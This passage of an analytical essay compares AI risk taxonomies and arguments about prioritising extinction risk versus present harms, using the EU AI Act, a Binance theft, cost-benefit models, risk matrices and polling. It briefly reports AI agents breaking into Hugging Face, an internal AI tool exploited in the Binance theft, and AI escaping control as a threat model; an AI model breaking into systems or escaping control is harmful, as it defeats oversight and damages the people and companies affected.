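- **Unacceptable risk:** the Act bans certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people's behaviour and treats them badly because of it.
- **High risk:** systems that affect people's safety or rights, such as software for screening job applicants, must meet strict requirements.
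- **Limited risk:** developers and users have to be open about some systems. For example, a chatbot's users must be able to tell that it is a machine.
- **Minimal risk:** most other systems, such as spam filters, face few or no obligations under the Act.

The same language model may be part of a high-risk system when an employer uses it to rank applicants and part of a minimal-risk one when a reader uses it to summarise a novel. The tiers are legal categories, so they do not cover every danger. The Act exempts systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes, which leaves out many autonomous weapons.

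The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". The EU's code of practice, published in 2025, sets out how companies can meet these duties. Companies must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others.

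Bengio and colleagues note that the Act uses "systemic" differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. The difference is considerable:

| Risk in the Safety Report | Category in the Safety Report | One of the EU code's four systemic risks? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | Malicious use | No |
| Influence and manipulation | Malicious use | Yes |
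| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Yes |
| Biological and chemical risks | Malicious use | Yes |
| Reliability challenges | Malfunction | No |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Yes |
| Labour market impacts | Systemic | No |
| Risks to human autonomy | Systemic | No |

Bengio and colleagues call two risks systemic, but neither is among the code's four systemic risks, all of which they put under other headings. If a British official and an EU official agreed to share research on "systemic risks", the British official might send a study of unemployment and the EU official a test of whether a model can help build a weapon.

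### The Binance theft under four schemes

In late October 2026 hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. American investigators blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The hackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools, according to Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. The AI helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on Binance's digital wallets. Binance said 98 per cent of the affected assets had been replenished by 31 October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*).

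The table gives a plausible classification under four of the schemes, assuming that Binance created the AI tool:

| Scheme | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Criminals used an AI tool to steal |
| Critch and Russell | Type 2, bigger than expected | The tool's creators meant no harm and probably expected no major effect on society |
| MIT Repository, by domain | Privacy and security | Attackers exploited an AI system to gain access |
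| Shelby and colleagues | No clear place | The victims were not a marginalised group |

The first two schemes both sort by cause but give different answers, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider who used the AI, while Critch and Russell consider who created it. Hackers working for North Korea carried out the theft, but it does not belong under Critch and Russell's "state weaponisation". It would belong there if North Korea had built its own AI to rob the exchange, though Binance would have lost the same amount. A theft from one company may also be too small to belong in their taxonomy.

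These two answers are compatible but suggest different responses. Classifying the theft as "misuse" directs attention to catching the thieves, while classifying it as "bigger than expected" directs attention to companies that give an internal tool wide access without considering what an intruder could do with it. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, emphasised the employees' "vibe coding", or letting AI write software from plain-language instructions. If commercial pressure encouraged that habit, the theft would also have a structural cause.

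The theft is harder to classify with the Repository, because two people could use it correctly and still disagree. One subdomain covers attacks on AI systems and the tools that developers use, which fits the theft well. But cyberattacks carried out with AI have a subdomain under a different domain, malicious actors and misuse, and the theft fits there too if the hackers made Binance's AI do part of the work. The choice of subdomain would determine whether a yearly total of losses from malicious actors included the $6.3 billion. The causal taxonomy is easier to apply here because a human caused the harm, intentionally and after deployment.

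In Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy, the nearest match is economic loss, a subtype of allocative harm. Their definition covers resources that a system withholds from marginalised groups, which excludes robbery. The taxonomy was not meant for such cases, so this case is a poor test of how well it describes discrimination.

### Coverage and overlap

Taxonomies are easiest to compare by coverage. Slattery and colleagues found that the documents in the Repository covered an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, ranging from one to 20. Only 7 per cent included risks from several AI systems interacting, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Only 3 per cent included the welfare of AI systems.

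The Repository covers far more than any of these documents, but only what people have already written down. It excludes documents in languages other than English and taxonomies for single industries. Critch and Russell's tree can include societal harms that nobody has thought of yet, but its categories are less informative. For example, Type 3 could include both widespread anxiety in a generation and a famine.

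Overlap between categories matters most when a taxonomy is used for counting. A checklist is nearly as useful if fraud appears twice, but a statistician who counts fraud twice will get the wrong total. The Repository's causal categories do not overlap, partly because coders put mixed and unclear cases under "other", which contains a fifth to a third of the entries in each part of the causal taxonomy. The domains do overlap. AI-written propaganda, for example, could go under misinformation or malicious actors. Coders had to pick the most relevant domain for each entry, so the totals count each entry once but don't show how many risks fit two domains.

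### Agreement between coders

A category is of limited use if two careful people put the same event in different ones. The simplest measure is how often they agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders label incidents "accident" or "misuse", and each coder uses each label half the time. They would agree on 50 per cent of incidents by chance. If they agree on 75 per cent, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For ordered categories such as severity, researchers often use a weighted version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

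The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.56 for the EU AI Act's tiers and only 0.31 for the severity of harm, levels that statisticians usually call "moderate" and "fair". The reviewers had incomplete reports and different levels of experience, and with ten incidents a single changed answer can shift a score noticeably. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about relying on one person's rating of severity. Extremity is hard to judge even after the harm has happened, and forecasters have less information than these reviewers had.

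The researchers also tested eight language models against the classifications that the reviewers agreed on after discussion. On the EU tiers, four of the models did worse than chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with those classifications at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other on all five taxonomies tested. But the researchers had used the same ten incidents to write the clarifications, so the model may do worse on new ones.

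Nobody has run a comparable test of the Repository's 1,725 entries with outside coders. One reviewer coded each entry and discussed difficult cases with colleagues. If outside coders disagreed with some of the coding, the large differences would probably remain, such as 62 per cent of risks occurring after deployment and 13 per cent before, but the smaller gap between risks caused by AI (42 per cent) and by humans (38 per cent) might disappear.

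### Use to a decision-maker

The best taxonomy depends on the decision it is meant to inform. An engineer testing a voice assistant can use Shelby and colleagues' subtypes as a checklist, starting with whether some speakers have to repeat themselves. A company selling hiring software in Europe needs the AI Act's tiers because they determine its legal duties, even if they match the level of danger only roughly. An investigator who looks for accident, misuse and structural causes after a disaster is less likely to stop at the first person to blame.

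The Repository is less useful to someone with a limited budget because, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, it does not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks affect one another. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has tried to fill part of this gap with Saeri and colleagues' survey of experts.

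## From classification to priority: arguments about what to work on first

Classifying a concern on the four dimensions is not enough to decide whether to work on it first. Suppose two concerns match on capability, timing, certainty and extremity, but 5,000 researchers already study one and only five study the other. One more researcher would probably achieve more in the smaller field.

Besides moral views, as Prunkl and Whittlestone point out, priorities depend on whether people think they can forecast or influence the future.

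### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A common way to compare problems is to ask how much good one more unit of effort would do. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, created a framework for this. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a quantitative version, with three factors:

- **Importance** (or scale): how much good it would do to solve the problem
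- **Tractability** (or solvability): how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve
- **Neglectedness**: the percentage by which one more person or dollar would increase the resources

Multiplying them gives the good that an extra dollar does, because the units in the middle cancel:

good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

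The next table uses invented figures to compare two problems. It assumes that a small increase in spending achieves a proportional share of what doubling the spending would achieve.

| | AI-aided pandemics | Faulty dosing software in hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths over ten years | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of the problem that doubling the budget would solve | 2% | 20% |
| Current budget | $500 million | $10 million |
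| Increase from an extra $1 million | 0.2% | 10% |
| Share of the problem that the extra $1 million would solve | 0.004% | 2% |
| Deaths prevented by the extra $1 million | 40 | 1,000 |

The risk from pandemics is 20 times larger, but an extra $1 million prevents 25 times as many deaths if it goes to dosing software. This result depends heavily on current budgets. If pandemics received only $5 million, an extra $1 million would increase that budget by 20 per cent and prevent 4,000 deaths.

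The ranking applies only to the next unit of effort. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so each further million spent on dosing software would do less good, and eventually work on pandemics would become the better choice. A large foundation might therefore fund both.

80,000 Hours cites ageing as an example of a huge problem that may be a poor choice to work on. Ageing accounts for almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and very few institutes try to prevent its causes, but many scientists think preventing them would be extremely hard.

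Tractability is usually the hardest factor to score because it requires a forecast. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post about the framework, argues that tractability matters less than people think. One of its assumptions is that each doubling of resources solves about as much of a problem as the last. 80,000 Hours' scores for importance cover a range of 100 million to one, so if the post is right, a very large difference in importance will usually outweigh a difference in tractability. The post allows for exceptions when nobody has a feasible plan, which Andrew Ng claimed was the case for advanced AI.

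### The argument for putting extreme risks first

The case for starting with existential risk has five premises:

1. **Size:** an existential catastrophe would be far worse than other harms.
2. **Probability:** it is likely enough to justify action.
3. **Tractability:** people can reduce the risk now.
4. **Neglect:** too few people are trying to.
5. **Equal concern:** future people matter as much as people alive today.

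The fifth premise makes the first much stronger, because extinction would prevent all future lives. The fifth premise is also central to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the bolder view that the far future is the most important consideration in deciding what to do today.

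In *Summary*, a digest of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, Thornley reports how they estimate the number of future people. If humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving on Earth for another billion years, with ten billion lives per century, the expected number of future lives is 10^14. They consider 10^24 a reasonable minimum when they allow for settlements in space or conscious digital minds.

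They also estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would lower the risk of extinction over the next century by about one in 2.2 million. With 10^24 future lives at stake, that saves around 200 million expected lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for the best near-term projects. With 10^14 lives, however, it saves only about 0.018 per $100, slightly fewer than the near-term projects, so nearly all of the advantage comes from the assumption about space and digital minds.

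*High risk, low reward*, a paper in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, raises a different objection: a long future is valuable only if humanity survives the later dangers too. In its simplest model, every century has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and the expected value of later ones. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so the gain is:

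*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Since *f* cannot be more than 1, even removing this century's risk entirely would be worth only one century of human life. Halving a 20 per cent risk would be worth half a century.

The usual reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply. If it fell to 0.1 per cent per century after this one, surviving this century would be worth 1,000 centuries of human life. Halving a 20 per cent risk would then be worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 centuries. According to the paper, this hypothesis is poorly supported. People who think that a well-designed superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers have a reason to believe it, but their forecast is also uncertain. The objection weakens claims that avoiding extinction has astronomical value, but the case for avoiding it remains strong, since a century of human life includes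 the lives of everyone alive now.

**Probability.** Critics call it fanatical to pursue tiny chances of enormous gains. Thornley gives the example of spending $1 billion on a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe when the same money would almost certainly help many people today. Greaves and MacAskill reply that rejecting such gambles altogether also has implausible consequences, and that the probabilities may not be so small.

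The second reply is more convincing about the overall risk than about any single project. A 5 per cent risk of extinction is not tiny, but the chance that one research grant will prevent it may be. A much smaller risk could still matter. *The Economics of p(doom)* calculates that society should refuse to develop transformative AI if the immediate risk of extinction is at least 0.28 per cent, even if the AI would raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year.

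**Tractability.** Even people who accept the danger may be unable to tell whether their work reduces it. Research that makes AI more reliable could also make it more profitable and so speed up a dangerous race. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people who don't know what would help can pay for research to find out, or invest money to use later. Investing is a good answer if advanced AI is 50 years away. If it may arrive within five, the work is more urgent but no more tractable, and investing is a much weaker answer because there would be little time to learn what to spend the money on.

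**Neglect.** *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a 2024 estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. In a large field, that can still be a lot of work. If researchers published 200,000 AI papers in a year, 2 per cent would be 4,000. Companies also do some useful work because customers want reliable products. 80,000 Hours recommends counting this indirect effort under tractability rather than neglectedness, because people who join later will find that others have already tried some of the promising ideas.

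TheVALUE of more work depends on how much the next paper would add. If a field has grown tenfold since the last count, the next dollar will do only about a tenth as much good as we would estimate from the old figures, other things being equal. A supporter can reply that 4,000 papers may still be far too few for a danger to everyone alive, but this counts the size of the danger twice, because the formula already includes it.

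Many people think it is important to improve people's lives but not to create more happy people. On this "person-affecting" view, it is no loss to future people if they never exist, so the calculation should exclude most of the 10^24 lives. Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI could also determine how well future people live. Preventing a future of miserable lives matters even to someone who sees no value in creating happy ones. This reply supports work on the values of advanced AI more than work to prevent extinction.

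In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object that if the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, as longtermists argue, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk. Governments might have to build sealed underground colonies, for example, whose residents train to restart civilisation. Most voters would reject such a policy, so Shulman and Thornley look for an argument that democratic governments could use.

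### The case from people alive now

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's figures for 2021 range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

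Shulman and Thornley apply the lowest figure to a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define such a catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and then calculate the programme's value in five steps:

1. The world will have fewer than nine billion people, so each American's chance of dying in the catastrophe is at least 5/9.
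2. The programme therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 expected lives in a population of 330 million.
3. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit might come only after ten years. Discounting it by 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion.
5. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so their share is about $517 billion.

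The programme is worth its cost even without counting foreigners or future generations. The weakest step in the argument is the estimate that it would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is Shulman and Thornley's judgement. If the true reduction were below about 0.08 points, the benefits to Americans alive today would not justify the cost.

We also learn little about AI from the total, because most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By the same method, counting all the American lives saved, that spending would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. The cost-to-loss threshold is therefore low in this case.

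Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). For comparison, Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3 per cent.

Being willing to pay for safety is not enough if the money achieves little, so Jones includes the effectiveness of spending. In his model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers:

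effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The 0.01 means a 1 per cent increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent of its current level. The 180 is the value of a life divided by a year's consumption per person. In most of the scenarios Jones tries, even with no weight on future generations, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, or roughly $280 billion in the United States. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with ineffective spending.

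Jones had to assume the range of effectiveness, because nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety research lowers the risk of extinction. His model is good evidence that the case for spending does not depend on longtermism. It does not establish that extreme risks should come first, because a project to correct hospital software could pass the same test by a wider margin.

### The argument for putting present harms first

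The first argument for prioritising present harms is that they are certain. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, whom Sætra and Danaher quote, wanted people to concentrate on privacy, bias and AI's environmental and social effects because these things "are actually happening". But certainty gets no extra weight in an expected-value calculation, where saving 100 people for certain counts the same as a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000.

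Certainty still helps a funder avoid mistakes. Suppose 20 projects are equally good, but some estimates of their benefits are much rougher than others. The highest estimate will probably be a rough one that is far too high, so a funder who always picks the highest estimate will tend to choose projects that do less good than expected. Supporters of work on extreme risks can reply that the funder should reduce rough estimates instead of ignoring them. If a project still looks best after the funder has divided its estimate by ten, its uncertainty is a poor reason to reject it.

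Present harms also provide feedback from real cases, which can make work on them more effective. Suppose engineers have ten ideas for correcting a hiring program, and only one works, preventing 1,000 wrongful rejections. Testing all ten on past applications and keeping the best would prevent ten times as many wrongful rejections as picking an idea at random, which would prevent 100 on average.

Studies of current agents provide some feedback about extreme risks too, but researchers can't test a method against human extinction and correct it afterwards. Feedback is also a poor guide to slow harms. A test of the hiring program might show fewer rejections this year but miss the program's effect on where young people choose to study.

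A third reason concerns people whom AI has already harmed. If a government's fraud-detection software wrongly stopped a family's benefits, the government owes that family a correction and repayment, even if spending the money on research would do more good. Greaves and MacAskill's argument allows for such duties. They say people should choose the actions with by far the best effects when the personal sacrifice is fairly small and the actions "do not violate any serious moral constraints". Refusing to repay the family could violate such a constraint.

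This duty falls mainly on those who caused or permitted the harm. A university researcher who had nothing to do with the software does not owe the family compensation, and may choose to work on a different problem. The duty is also more to repay victims than to do research, so it gives governments and companies a strong reason to set aside money for their victims but is a weaker guide to what an independent scientist should study.

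The last reason is priority for the worst off, for which Prunkl and Whittlestone cite Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority* (1991). On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose one project would raise the wellbeing of 100 comfortable people by three points each, and another would raise that of 100 very poor people by two points each. The first does more good in total, by 300 points to 200. If benefits to the very poor count double, the second is better, by 400 to 300.

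Giving priority to the worst off favours work on welfare software over work on a faulty music app. It may not favour work on present harms over work on extreme ones, because a catastrophe would kill the poor too, perhaps before anyone else, and people living under a permanent AI dictatorship might be worse off than anyone alive today. Someone who holds this principle could still prefer welfare software because they think research would hardly lower the risk of catastrophe, but that argument depends on a claim about tractability as well as on the moral principle.

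### Ordinary risk management

Sætra and Danaher propose that both communities use the methods companies already use to manage very different risks together. They compare AI to a chemical manufacturer, where competent managers would work to prevent spills this year and also prepare for the day when the whole business model fails.

Their main tool is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. They tentatively rate an AI that escapes control and causes extinction as low likelihood and very high impact, bias as extremely likely but lower impact, and the environmental effects of data centres as likely with medium or low impact. They stress that a proper analysis might change any of these ratings.

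They add two principles from the Institute of Risk Management, a professional body. Proportionality means that the effort spent on a risk should match its level. Alignment (unrelated to the alignment of AI systems) means that managers should consider all the risks together, so that their responses fit with one another. Managers can respond to a risk in four ways:

- **Tolerate it:** a company acknowledges the warning about extinction but does nothing about it for now.
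- **Treat it:** an employer tests its hiring software for bias and corrects it.
- **Transfer it:** a hospital buys insurance against errors by its software.
- **Terminate the activity:** developers stop training more powerful models, as the open letter of March 2023 asked them to do temporarily.

Sætra and Danaher note that transferring a risk, for example to an insurer, is attractive to a company but does not solve the problem for society. Insurance would not help with extinction, because nobody would be left to pay the claim.

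The proposal usefully separates recognising a risk from acting on it, so a bias researcher can include extinction on the grid without agreeing to spend money on it. But proportionality conflicts with the framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness. In the invented example, it would direct more effort to pandemics because they are the larger risk, even though the next $1 million would save more lives in hospitals. Sætra and Danaher partly avoid this problem by saying that managers should also assess how much better a risk could be controlled, but the grid's two axes don't include this.

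### How risk matrices misrank risks

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the small, frequent leak "medium" and the large one "high". But the small leak loses 1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much as the large one.

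Errors are most likely when severe events are rare and mild ones common. Suppose a simple matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.5 as high. It rates a risk "medium" if one score is high, and "low" if neither is. In this invented example, the two scores always add up to 0.9:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
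| Biased job advertisements | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | Medium |
| Large-scale fraud | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | Low |
| Failure of a power grid | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | Medium |

Fraud is more than twice as large a risk as either of the others, yet it gets the lowest rating. Along this line, every risk the matrix rates "low" is larger than every risk it rates "medium", so ranking them by coin toss would give better results. Cox called such matrices "worse than useless". The problem applies to Sætra and Danaher's proposal because their examples follow the same pattern, with bias common but less severe and extinction unlikely but very severe.

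More careful colouring does not remove the difficulty. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that only one colour scheme for a three-by-three matrix meets Cox's basic conditions for consistency. That scheme colours the whole bottom row green, the lowest priority, because even a severe event in that row may have a probability near zero. An official who put extinction in the "low likelihood" row would have to give it the lowest priority, whether its probability was 5 per cent or one in a billion.

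It is less clear how often such errors occur in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a matrix on 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were generally rarer, which is the pattern that causes these errors, but the matrix still ranked the medium risks above the low ones. It misranked risks only after the researchers added invented infections. However, some risks in the "low" category were 1,000 times as large as others in it. The researchers advise continuing to use matrices to inform decisions, but not letting the ratings determine them.

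Krisper would replace matrices with estimated ranges of probabilities and losses. That seems better for AI, because a category such as "very high impact" could contain both an accident that kills 1,000 people and the death of all eight billion. Describing a rough estimate of extinction risk as "low" would only hide how rough the estimate is.

### Who chooses the risks

Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that some people regard scoring risks as a political act, because choosing certain risks favours certain points of view. Using numbers would not answer this objection, which concerns what goes on the grid. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people concerned with existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres link longtermism to an ideology with roots in eugenics. Sætra and Danaher doubt that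 critics like these would agree to fill in a matrix together.

The way a committee divides up its list can affect the outcome even if every member is honest. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones because a narrow definition can pick out the most promising part, so "malaria" will look more pressing than "global health". If a committee compared "discrimination" as a whole with one especially promising method for controlling AI agents, the method would have an unfair advantage.

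A matrix covers what might happen, so compensation for past harm may not appear on it. A family whose benefits the government stopped would count only as evidence about future cases. Sætra and Danaher reply that critics can use the framework to make their case, for example by arguing that others have given existential risk too much weight. This reply is reasonable when people disagree about the size of a risk, but it offers less to someone who objects to who drew up the list, unless that person can change the list before scoring begins.

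## Whether attention to existential risk distracts from present harms

Some critics think that talk of existential risk does damage however large the risk is. The distraction argument is the claim that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. *Nature*'s editors made a version of it in 2023, and several well-known critics repeated it in the autumn of 2026. It has four premises:

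1. Attention, money or some other resource is limited.
2. Existential risk takes a share of it.
3. At least part of that share would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. Present harms do not get the loss back in another way.

Suppose a foundation starts spending $3 million a year on existential risk. It would otherwise have spent $1 million of this on biased software and $2 million on museums, so work on biased software loses $1 million. But if publicity about the new programme persuades other donors to give $1.5 million to work on biased software, that work ends up $500,000 better off. In general, present harms lose out only if:

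*sE* > *R*

*E* is the amount of resources that goes to existential risk, *s* is the fraction of *E* that would otherwise have gone to present harms, and *R* is the amount that comes back to present harms. People disagree about *s* and *R*, which are hard to measure because they depend on what people would have done if nobody had warned them about extinction. They rarely dispute that resources are limited or that some go to existential risk.

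The answer may also differ from one resource to another:

| Resource | What would count as distraction |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction |
| Media coverage | Journalists publish fewer reports on present harms than they otherwise would |
| Funding | Donors or governments give less to work on present harms |
| Talent | Researchers who would have studied present harms study existential risk instead |
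| Lawmaking | Legislators drop or delay measures against present harms |

### Recent versions of the argument

*AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) quotes Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, who said that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse but that the focus on existential risk "is stealing all the attention". He expects that if the panic settles on "it's going to kill us all", people won't be able to talk about anything else. Mollick wants more discussion of how AI could help workers instead of replacing them, and of how it is damaging schools but could also become a universal tutor, so his complaint is partly about neglected benefits.

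The science writer Ball (2026) makes the distraction argument in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. In a second article, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that society has let the AI industry set the terms of the debate.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) thinks a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors respond to each warning by investing billions more. If he is right, the warnings make some present harms worse as well as drawing attention away from them.

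AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, is more concerned with money and policy. In a position paper for the organisation, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take long-term risks seriously but object to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives while existing models urgently need regulation.

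### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Public concern is the easiest of the five resources to study experimentally, because researchers can show people different news and compare their answers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, having preregistered their hypotheses and methods.

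| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

Each study had four groups. Three of them read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about the existential risks of AI, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

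Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Study 1 asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix two judgments, so Study 2 asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 used all three questions.

The table gives the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines:

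| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
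| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Anyone who tests many hypotheses will get some low values by luck. Study 2 had 27 hypotheses, and if all the effects were zero, an average of 27 × 0.05 = 1.35 would still meet that threshold. The adjusted values correct for this.

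The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive, although only one of the six is statistically significant after the adjustment. In Study 3, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and rated the impact of the two about equally.

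The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, the best evidence for distraction in the experiments. Its unadjusted *p*-value was below 0.01, and the adjusted value only just missed the usual threshold. Study 3 did not replicate the result. The true effect probably lies between about −0.2 and +0.4, a range estimated from Study 3's unadjusted *p*-value of 0.45. A fall as large as 0.42 therefore looks unlikely, but a fall of 0.1 is still possible.

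Two differences between the studies might each explain part of the gap. In Study 2 each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while in Study 3 everyone rated all of them. Also, half of the participants in Study 2 were British.

### What the experiments could not measure

Reading five headlines takes a few minutes, so the experiments could not test the effects of weeks of heavy news coverage. The data also come from the first half of 2024, when fewer people had heard a researcher at an AI company predict extinction.

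A more basic limit is that the rating scales did not make participants choose between the two kinds of harm. A participant could rate both 9 out of 10, but someone with one free evening has to choose which harm to attend a public meeting about. The experiments also included rankings and a petition for responsible AI development, which are closer to real choices, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion about distraction on the three ratings.

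People's attitudes are also only indirect evidence of what institutions do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the argument that existential risk distracts individuals from present harms, but considers the questions of funding, expertise and regulation still open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around already documented harms.

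### Opinion polls in 2026

The surge of publicity in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, exposed people to much more coverage than five headlines. Worry about ordinary harms was already high before then. In March, 84 per cent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83 per cent about its effect on privacy, while 41 per cent were concerned that some technology would end the human race. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States rose from 73 per cent in 2025 to 79 per cent in 2026. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported growing concern among young adults, who feared for their jobs.

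Three weeks after Coxon's resignation, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. If fear of extinction had replaced everyday worries, that figure should have fallen.

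Other polls from the autumn also found both kinds of worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans feared AI models would harm people by acting on their own, and that many were concerned about jobs. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that Americans in a Chapman University survey published in October were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change.

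These polls are consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's result, but they have no control group. AI agents broke into Hugging Face between Quinnipiac's two polls, and fear of job loss was already growing. Either could have raised worry about everyday harms enough to hide any decrease caused by talk of extinction.

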